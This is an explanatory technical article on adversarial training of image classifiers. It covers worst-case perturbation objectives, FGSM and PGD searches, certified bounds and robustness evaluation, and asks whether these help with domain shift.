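# Training models on worst-case bounded perturbations, and what it does for robustness to domain shift

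## The worst-case objective and why it might help with domain shift

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to altered versions of its training examples. For each example, the procedure searches a small region around the input for the alteration that most increases the model's error score, then adjusts the model to do better on that altered input. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s to protect image classifiers against deliberate tampering. Some have since proposed it for domain shift, a broader problem in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, whether or not an attacker is involved.

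### Standard training and domain shift

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns a label y, such as "cow". Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad a prediction is: the loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Standard training chooses the parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

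$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Training a model to minimise its average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation. If those examples and the later data come from the same distribution, a low average loss on a large sample is good evidence of a low average loss on new cases. This reasoning fails when the distributions differ. In *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems follow human intentions, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) warn that a large difference can cause severe errors.

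It helps to distinguish three kinds of domain shift. A corruption degrades the recording of a scene but not the scene itself, as when a sensor adds noise or a lens blurs the picture. A change of source or style alters the whole look of the data, as when a model trained on photographs has to label drawings of the same objects. In the third kind, the look may stay the same while the link between features and labels changes. Ji and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which green grass strongly predicts the label "cow". Grass is then a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. The animal's shape is a core feature, whose relation to the label holds across domains. A model that relied on the grass would struggle to recognize a cow on a beach. Real shifts often combine all three kinds.

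### From adversarial examples to a worst-case loss

Adversarial training grew out of a different concern, that tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a noise pattern scaled by 0.005 changes the label to "airliner", with 99% confidence.

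The pattern looks like noise, but its effect depends far more on its direction than on its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, and still got correct labels about half the time. Distortions computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

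Training against such changes requires defining which ones are allowed. A perturbation, written δ, is the vector added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All perturbations whose norm is at most ε form a norm ball of radius ε. An ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε, independently of the others. An ℓ2 ball limits the combined change across the whole image, so a perturbation can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more.

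In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for using the ℓ∞ ball that has nothing to do with attackers. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that precision. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, however, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) say that the right perturbation region depends on the problem, and they mention small rotations and translations as natural changes that norm balls do not capture.

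With the region in place, adversarial training replaces the loss on each example by the highest loss in the region around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each example while the parameters are held fixed. The outer minimisation then changes the parameters to lower the average of those worst losses. Setting ε to zero gives standard training. Replacing the maximum with an average over random changes gives ordinary data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the examples.

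The label y stays fixed while the input moves, so the objective assumes that no perturbation in the region changes the correct answer. That is safe for a tiny radius but doubtful for a large one. If the true worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can make the model get that example wrong, which is a guarantee that augmentation does not offer. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside the region.

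### Where the objective came from

The min-max form took a few years to settle. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continuously replaced part of it with fresh ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. On a small MNIST network this brought the test error below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training. They saw the improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers. The search was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step along the sign of the loss gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Their training loss was a mixture of clean and perturbed terms:

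$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

They chose the equal weighting as a first guess and, since it worked, did not explore others.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) defined the full min-max objective over norm balls in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, and *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) also set the problem up in min-max form. This version omits the clean term and the weight α, so every parameter update uses only perturbed examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) organised the subject around the same formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They treated attacks as attempts to solve the inner problem and defences as attempts to solve the outer one, and used projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step search, to find the perturbations.

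Robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics, looks for solutions that hold up under the worst case of uncertain data. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) applied the idea to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the plane with the widest gap. They proved that the usual penalty on large weights amounts to training against a worst-case disturbance whose total size across all samples is capped. They criticised earlier work as overly conservative because it let every sample receive its own worst disturbance at the same time, as adversarial training of neural networks also does.

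Xu and colleagues gave several reasons for worst-case training. One was that spam senders adapt their messages to get past a filter. Another was that training and test samples may come from different processes, which is domain shift, though they did not use that term.

### The linear case

The inner maximum has a formula for a linear classifier, though not for a neural network, and this formula shows what the method requires of a model. Let the weights be w and the label y be +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the classifier is right and larger when it is more confident in the correct label. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most.

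A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Over a norm ball of radius ε, the lowest value this can take is −ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, defined as the largest value of w·z over all vectors z of norm at most 1. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ln\!\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\right) = \ln\!\left(1+e^{-\left(y\,w\cdot x\,-\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*\right)}\right)$$

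The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ case. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the result for an arbitrary norm and a broad class of convex losses.

Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.2. The clean margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

| Region | Worst perturbation | Fall in margin | Margin left | Logistic loss |
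|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| ℓ∞ ball | (−0.2, +0.2) | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| ℓ2 ball | (−0.179, +0.089) | 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.447 | 1.053 | 0.299 |
| ℓ1 ball | (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.287 |

The ℓ∞ perturbation moves both inputs by the full 0.2, each against the sign of its weight. The ℓ1 perturbation applies its entire allowed change to the input with the larger weight.

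With two inputs, the margin falls only modestly. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, it falls by εmn under the ℓ∞ norm, so the drop grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

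Training on the worst-case loss thus rewards a large margin relative to the dual norm of the weights. This resembles weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues stress one difference. Weight decay adds its penalty to the loss, whereas worst-case training subtracts ε‖w‖\* from the margin inside the loss, so the penalty fades once the margin is large. In the example, reducing the margin by 0.6 adds 0.14 to the loss when the margin starts at 1.5, but only 0.002 when it starts at 6. When a model cannot fit its training data well, the penalty does not fade and makes the underfitting worse.

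Theorists still study the linear problem, as in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), which considers logistic regression with an ℓ∞ ball. It is unclear how much of this analysis applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this from a direct test. Many networks are piecewise linear, and in that test an input and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The closed form helps explain what the objective rewards, but it is a poor estimate of a deep network's worst-case loss.

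### The argument for expecting help

Ji and colleagues regard failure on adversarial examples as a case of distribution-shift failure. The training and deployment distributions differ because someone may construct inputs to defeat the model in use, which doesn't happen with the training data. On their account, adversarial training works by widening the training distribution until the gap closes. Mądry and Kolter begin their tutorial similarly, by observing that people do not use machine learning on the distributions they trained it on. They then introduce adversarial examples as one of the things that can go wrong as a result.

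Classifying adversarial inputs as one kind of shifted data seems right, but it does not follow that training on them helps with the other kinds, because the widened distribution contains only points from the chosen region. Ji and colleagues do not claim that it does. For spurious features, they mostly discuss a separate family of methods that compare the model's losses across several training distributions.

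Xu and colleagues made a more specific argument by treating the test sample as a perturbed copy of the training sample. They showed that, for support vector machines, when the total perturbation has a known bound, the penalty on the weights limits how far the test error can exceed the training error. The proof does not require both samples to come from the same distribution. The analogous claim for adversarial training is that if every input met in use lies within ε of a training example with the same label, then the worst-case loss on the training examples is an upper bound on the loss in use. Shaham and colleagues expect better test results from a weaker assumption, that many test points lie close to training points of the same class.

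Early evidence suggested that the benefit extends beyond attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's error on ordinary MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But those digits came from the same distribution as the training set, so the result is only weak evidence about domain shift. The same paper contrasts common augmentations such as translations, which imitate changes expected in the test data, with adversarial perturbations, which produce inputs "unlikely to occur naturally". This contrast suggests that the benefit may not extend to domain shift.

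### How far away a mild shift is

The ceiling on the loss is useful only if shifted data fall inside the region, and arithmetic suggests they rarely do. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of this size. The longest perturbation in that region changes every value by the full 8/255 and has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

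Adding 0.1 to every value in the image makes it slightly paler, but a person would still label it without hesitation. If no value is clipped at 1, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 25.5/255, more than three times the radius, and an ℓ2 length of 5.54. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same ℓ2 length, and its largest single change usually exceeds 0.3. Turning a photograph into a drawing, or moving a cow from a meadow to a beach, changes many of the values by much more than that.

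Enlarging the region to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 would include the brighter image, but also every other pattern of changes up to 0.1, and the model must keep its loss low on the worst of them. Most of the training would then go toward handling patterns that no camera or change of weather will produce.

A small perturbation region can still protect against a shift that lies well outside it if the shift does not line up with the directions to which the model is most sensitive, though the objective does not guarantee this. Consider a linear classifier on the same 3,072 values, with weights that all have size m and random signs. The worst perturbation with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lowers its margin by 8/255 × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. Adding 0.1 to every value changes the margin by 0.1 times the sum of the weights, which is typically around 5m because the positive and negative weights largely cancel.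 A margin large enough to withstand the worst-case perturbation therefore also withstands the brightness change. If all the weights had the same sign, brightening would change the margin by 307m and the protection could fail.

Robey's thesis treats perturbations and distribution shifts as separate problems, in separate parts. The part on distribution shifts has its own algorithms and includes domain generalisation, the task of training on one or more source domains for use on an unseen target domain.

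The cow on the grass looks like the hardest case. With a radius of 8/255, every perturbed version of a photograph of a cow in a field still shows the same cow in the same field, so adversarial training adds no examples without the grass. It can still change how much the model relies on the grass, because the worst-case loss penalises reliance on cues that small perturbations can easily change. Whether this helps depends on which cue is more robust. A large green area may well survive a small perturbation better than an animal's outline, in which case adversarial training would push the model towards relying on the grass.

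## Searching the region for the worst perturbation

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation. For a deep network, training has to search for it at every update, and the model learns to withstand only the perturbations the search finds. So if an adversarially trained model does badly on shifted data, the cause may be the worst-case objective itself or a search that failed to find the worst perturbations.

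### Why the search is approximate

With the parameters held fixed, the loss of a deep network can rise and fall many times across the perturbation region, so a search that climbs to one peak may miss a higher one elsewhere. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every network. Exact solvers exist, but they are slow. Kaulen and colleagues allowed theirs up to 1,000 seconds per image when checking finished models. Training needs far more searches than testing. One hundred passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 require five million searches, which would take 58 days at one second each.

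So training uses whatever perturbation a quick search returns, and the loss there can only be a lower bound on the true worst loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{found}}, y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The outer minimisation lowers the training loss, which is the loss at the perturbation the search finds. When the search is strong, the true worst loss in the region tends to fall too. When it is weak, the parameters can change so that the search misses the perturbations with the highest loss, and the training loss then falls while the true worst loss stays high.

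### One gradient step

FGSM replaces the loss near x by a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. Then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \approx\ L(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta$$

This is the linear case again, with g in place of the weights. Under the ℓ∞ norm, g·δ is largest when every input value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is largest when δ points the same way as g. Hence

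$$\delta_{\infty} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁ for the ℓ∞ step and ε‖g‖₂ for the ℓ2 step. With g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (+0.1, −0.1), with a predicted rise of 0.7, and the ℓ2 step is (+0.06, −0.08), with a predicted rise of 0.5. The ℓ∞ step depends only on the sign of each slope, so an input value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

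Both answers are exact only for the linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues found that for small radii, the real loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM lands near the points a longer search finds. This no longer holds at larger radii.

### Several steps, with a return to the region

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. Despite its full name, projected gradient descent, it climbs the loss here.

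1. Start at a random perturbation inside the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed input.
3. Take a step of size α, along the sign of the gradient for an ℓ∞ ball or along the gradient itself for an ℓ2 ball.
4. If the result lies outside the region, replace it by the nearest point inside. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, K.

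For an ℓ∞ ball, one round is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

and the projection simply clips each value to the range from −ε to +ε. For an ℓ2 ball, it shrinks the whole vector to length ε if the vector is longer than that. Implementations usually also keep every pixel within its valid range.

Suppose the radius is 8/255, the step size is 2/255, and the perturbation to one pixel starts at a random value of +3/255. If raising the pixel increases the loss at each of the first three steps, the first step takes the perturbation to +5/255 and the second to +7/255. The third would take it to +9/255, so the projection limits it to +8/255. It stays there unless changes to other pixels reverse the sign of this pixel's gradient, in which case the next step takes it down to +6/255. FGSM cannot make this correction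 because it takes only one step.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a radius of 0.3. The seven CIFAR-10 steps add up to 14/255, which is enough to reach the edge from the centre but not to cross from one side to the other, so the random start still influences where a training search ends.

### Evidence from restarts

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues based their case for PGD largely on restarts. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients would find much higher losses, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that an isolated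 maximum with a higher loss might still exist.

Restarts mattered somewhat in their own tests. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under 40-step PGD from one start and 90.4% under the worst of 20 starts. Two starts can reach nearly the same loss even though only one of them makes the network mislabel the image.

In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) raised a different worry, that PGD with restarts explores too little of the region. They trained a model against a whole distribution of perturbations around each image, with a bonus for spread so that the distribution did not shrink to one point. Perturbations drawn from such a distribution were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance, against 1.56 for PGD with restarts, but were only about as effective at fooling a model. This suggests that PGD fell short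 more in the variety of perturbations it found than in how much they raised the loss.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, attacked an ordinary MNIST network with 20 runs of 1,000-step PGD, limiting each perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 10% of the image's. The attack succeeded on 9.79% of the test images. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes improved versions of PGD, succeeded on 28.01% at the same radius. This does not contradict the 2017 evidence, which concerned ℓ∞ regions, but it shows that many restarts of plain PGD do not guarantee finding the worst perturbation.

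### When single-step training collapses

Training with FGSM takes little compute, but it can fail suddenly. At first, accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD rise together. Then, often within a single epoch (one pass over the training data), accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy against FGSM keeps rising. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Because the training loss is computed on FGSM perturbations, developers have to run PGD on some examples during training to notice it. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists it among four major obstacles to practical use.

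The usual explanation is that the loss becomes strongly non-linear inside the region. Suppose t measures the distance along the FGSM direction, with t = 0 at the clean input and t = 1 at the edge of the region, and the loss is 1 + sin(πt). The loss is 1 at the clean input and slopes upward, so FGSM steps straight to t = 1, where the loss is again 1. The loss peaks at 2 when t = 0.5. Two PGD steps of 0.25 would reach that peak, but FGSM skips it. Training only on the endpoint does not penalize the peak, and the model can reduce its training loss by making the loss more non-linear.

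Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large radii produced networks with poor accuracy on clean images and no resistance to PGD. They attributed this to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the network can overfit.

Several remedies for this failure still use a single step. In 2020 Eric Wong and colleagues revived FGSM training by starting from a random point in the region, so that the step doesn't end at the same place every time. Johnson and Rim credit the success to this random start and a learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) that rises and falls during training. Dong and colleagues mention another safeguard, early stopping, which ends training before the collapse. A random start makes the failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially at larger radii.

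Gradient alignment penalizes the non-linearity directly. It compares the input gradient at the clean example with the gradient at a random point in the region, and increases the loss when the two point in different directions. In the example above, the slope is positive at t = 0 and negative at t = 0.75, so the penalty would discourage that shape. The comparison requires extra gradient computations, which offset part of the computation saved by taking a single step.

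Noise-based variants add stronger random noise before the step, and some let the noise go beyond the region and skip the projection afterwards. The FGSM step then starts from many different places, which makes it harder for the model to fit just a few endpoints. Zhao and colleagues describe less random methods, which take the starting perturbation from the previous batch, the previous epoch, or a running average of past gradients.

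### What the search costs

A forward pass computes the model's output and loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients of that loss. A standard update needs one of each. K-step PGD adds K more pairs to find the perturbation, so seven-step training needs eight pairs per update and 40-step training needs 41.

"Free" adversarial training avoids most of the extra passes. The backward pass that computes the parameter gradients can also compute the input gradient with little extra computation, so the method uses one pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It repeats this several times on the same batch, starting each time from the previous perturbation, and makes proportionally fewer passes over the dataset, so total computation stays close to that of standard training. The drawback is that the perturbation is always out of date, because each step uses the gradient from before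 the latest parameter update.

Johnson and Rim timed several methods on MNIST with one graphics card.

| Method | Forward-backward pairs per update | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | about 5.4 |
| One-step search | 2 | 7.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 32.3 |
| 40-step PGD | 41 | 110.5 |
| Low-rank training | 1, with a longer forward pass | 12.7 |

The count of passes exaggerates the cost here: 40-step training took about 20 times as long as standard training, not 41 times.

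Johnson and Rim's own low-rank method, in the last row, computes no input gradients. It applies to networks built from weighted sums and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. If a layer produces the values (2, −1), the ReLU turns them into (2, 0), a correction of (0, +1). The method passes each layer's correction through the remaining layers, leaving out their ReLUs, so that each layer gives one direction in output space. Training then penalises the model if moving its output a random amount along these directions would change the prediction. A single forward calculation gives all the directions, so there is no inner search.

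A related seven-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional input space does seem to capture much of the network's weakness. When Johnson and Rim removed those seven dimensions from AutoAttack's perturbations, the attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it only to 25.42%.

The training results are more modest. Johnson and Rim emphasise that their model matches three-step PGD training up to a relative ℓ2 radius of 0.02, meaning 2% of the image's length. But at that radius the attack does little damage even to the undefended model, which has 98.63% accuracy, compared with 98.97% for the low-rank model and 98.96% for three-step training. At a radius of 0.15, where the attack does serious damage, accuracy is 60.33% for the low-rank model and 76.03% for the 40-step model. Under an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, the figures are 12.57% and 47.76%. A decline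 with distance is expected, because the directions describe the network only near the clean input. The experiments cover only MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the approximation carries over to larger images.

### A higher loss is not always a wrong answer

Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss a misclassification. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Suppose that there are three classes and the region contains these two points:

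| Point | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.916 | right |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.799 | wrong |

A search for the highest loss selects P, where the model is still right, over Q, where it is wrong. This cannot happen with two classes, because the model is then wrong exactly when it gives the correct class a probability below one half.

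Training uses cross-entropy in place of the classification error because the error jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no useful gradient. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never lower than the error, so reducing it in the outer minimisation also limits the error. Raising it in the inner maximisation may not increase the error, because an upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

In a chapter of his thesis, Robey argues that adversarial training should be a non-zero-sum game. The usual objective is zero-sum because the search raises the same loss that the model update lowers. Robey's reformulation gives the search and the update different objectives. For each wrong class, the search looks for the perturbation that maximizes that class's score minus the correct class's score. It keeps the perturbation with the largest difference over all wrong classes, and a positive difference means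 that the model has made an error. The model update then lowers the cross-entropy at that perturbation. In the example, if probabilities serve as scores, the difference is −0.10 at P and +0.01 at Q, so this search would choose Q. However, searching separately for every wrong class takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 would need nine searches per image, and a dataset with a thousand classes would need 999.

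### Bounding the worst loss from above

Instead of searching for the worst perturbation, certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole region and adjusts the parameters to lower that bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the basis of the best current methods, computes the bound by turning each input value into an interval and passing the intervals through the network.

If a layer computes Wx + b, and its inputs have interval midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval.

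For the input (1, 0.5) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the input intervals are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose a layer has two units, u = 2x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ − 2x₂. The midpoint of u is 1.5 and its half-width is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, so u lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The midpoint of v is 0 and its half-width is also 0.6, so v lies between −0.6 and 0.6. After the ReLU, the intervals are 0.9 to 2.1 and 0 to 0.6.

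The margin in favour of the correct label is the first output minus the second. IBP takes the lowest value of the first and the highest of the second, which gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. This is too pessimistic, because the first output reaches its lowest value only when x₂ is 0.7, and the second reaches its highest only when x₂ is 0.3. IBP treats the outputs as independent, so it combines two values that cannot occur together.

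| Method | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search that stops at (0.8, 0.3) | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| True worst point, (0.8, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| IBP bound | 0.3 | 0.554 |

Because the bound on the margin is positive, IBP proves that no perturbation in the region can change the label. At a radius of 0.3, the bound falls to −0.3 and IBP can no longer prove this, even though the true lowest margin is still 0.6. The gap between the bound and the true lowest margin usually grows with each layer. Certified training therefore has to make the network easy to bound as well as robust, and the resulting models generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

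Newer methods combine the bound with a search. SABR uses PGD to find a high-loss point in the region and applies IBP only to a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss and the PGD loss. During training, both give up the guaranteed upper bound for better accuracy, and an exact solver then checks the finished network. CROWN-IBP instead tightens the bound by using linear functions rather than intervals for the final output.

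Each of these methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy (the share of test images with a proof of robustness), but earlier papers typically reported a single setting per method. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ran 300 automated tuning trials per method and benchmark and compared the whole range of achievable trade-offs. They found that much of the apparent progress came from poor tuning of the older methods. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 percentage points of clean accuracy over its best published results. SABR and MTL-IBP still led at that radius, but at 8/255 all the methods had broadly similar results, and the original IBP was among the best when clean accuracy had priority.

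The absolute accuracies in this comparison are probably too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, a common practice in the field that they call "clearly problematic". When they repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on separate validation data, every trade-off curve got worse. The proofs also cover only very small changes. Even the larger radius, 8/255, excludes the slight brightening described in the previous section.

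### Testing a finished model

Most developers test robustness by attacking the model rather than by proving it robust. For each test image, they search for a perturbation that fools the model, then count the images it still classifies correctly. This measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better search might fool the model on more images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

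Testing with a weak attack can produce impossible results. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, using only FGSM. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of just over 0.5 per pixel can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label reliably.

Weak attacks are especially misleading when a defence hides the gradient, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a model might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Small changes usually leave the rounded image unchanged, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet a perturbation that pushes many pixels across a rounding threshold may still fool the model. Johnson and Rim cite a survey of the defences presented at one conference, in which most relied on hidden or distorted gradients and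 failed once attackers accounted for this. They add that adversarial training with a multi-step search has consistently held up.

Testers can check for masked gradients with a transferred attack, in which they find perturbations using a different model and apply them to the model under test. If these perturbations reduce accuracy more than a direct attack does, masked gradients are probably weakening the direct attack. Johnson and Rim's low-rank model passed this check. Its accuracy was 94.94% under direct attack, 97.28% with perturbations from a second low-rank model and 98.47% with perturbations from the undefended model.

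AutoAttack makes testing more uniform by running four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. The attacks include versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they run, an attack that searches for the nearest point that the model labels differently, and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. Because the attacks work differently, a defence that blocks one may still fail against another. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack.

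A fixed test can still miss weaknesses peculiar to one defence, which an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence, may reveal. For the rounding model, the attacker might replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then check the resulting perturbations on the real model. Dong and colleagues observe that some methods with the best results against PGD later failed against other attacks, which they take as a probable sign of gradient masking. Adaptive tests are difficult to standardise because how convincing they are depends on how hard the tester tried.

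AutoAttack also reports accuracy at only one radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Suppose the smallest perturbations found for three images have sizes 2/255, 5/255 and 9/255. Robust accuracy is then two thirds at a radius of 4/255 and one third at 8/255, and the same three sizes give the accuracy at every other radius. The full curve of accuracy against radius matters because accuracy can drop sharply just beyond the radius used in training, as it did for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues soon after its training radius of 0.3.

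Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks, using 17 defended models to choose how many steps to give each attack, and tested the combination on 13 other models. They scored each test by how close its accuracy curve came to the lowest accuracy that any attack in their collection could achieve. With a budget of 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under the ℓ1 norm, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The margins under ℓ∞ were mostly a few tenths of a percentage point or less, so AutoAttack remains a good test there. The scoring also somewhat favours the new method, because the reference comes from the same collection of attacks and they had to piece together AutoAttack's curve from ten separate radii.

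The effect on rankings was larger. When Scionis and colleagues changed the radius from the benchmark's value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. The most robust model at the standard radius may therefore be a poor choice for a study of domain shift, where changes to the input have no fixed size.

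## Updating the model, and what the worst-case loss costs

Once the search has found a perturbation for each example, the outer minimisation updates the parameters. Mądry and colleagues treated the perturbed examples as ordinary training data, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and took a step in the opposite direction. It isn't obvious that such a step lowers the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters and can change when they do.

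### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, write the worst-case loss as

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

John Danskin published a theorem in the 1960s that gives the gradient of such a function. If the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and exactly one perturbation δ\* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

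with δ\* held fixed on the right-hand side. A small change in the parameters may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but near a maximum this shift hardly affects the loss, so the gradient can ignore it.

We can check the shortcut on the linear classifier from the first section, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. Its worst-case margin is w·x − 0.2(|w₁| + |w₂|), and differentiating this with respect to the weights gives (1 − 0.2, 0.5 + 0.2) = (0.8, 0.7). The shortcut holds the worst perturbation δ\* = (−0.2, +0.2) fixed and differentiates w·(x + δ\*), which gives the same gradient, x + δ\* = (0.8, 0.7).

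Training deep networks violates the theorem's conditions in two ways. ReLU units make the loss non-smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never reach a point where the loss isn't differentiable. To handle the approximate maximum, they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the perturbation PGD found is the worst. This is a weak guarantee, since the loss may still rise elsewhere in the full region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on good test results, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

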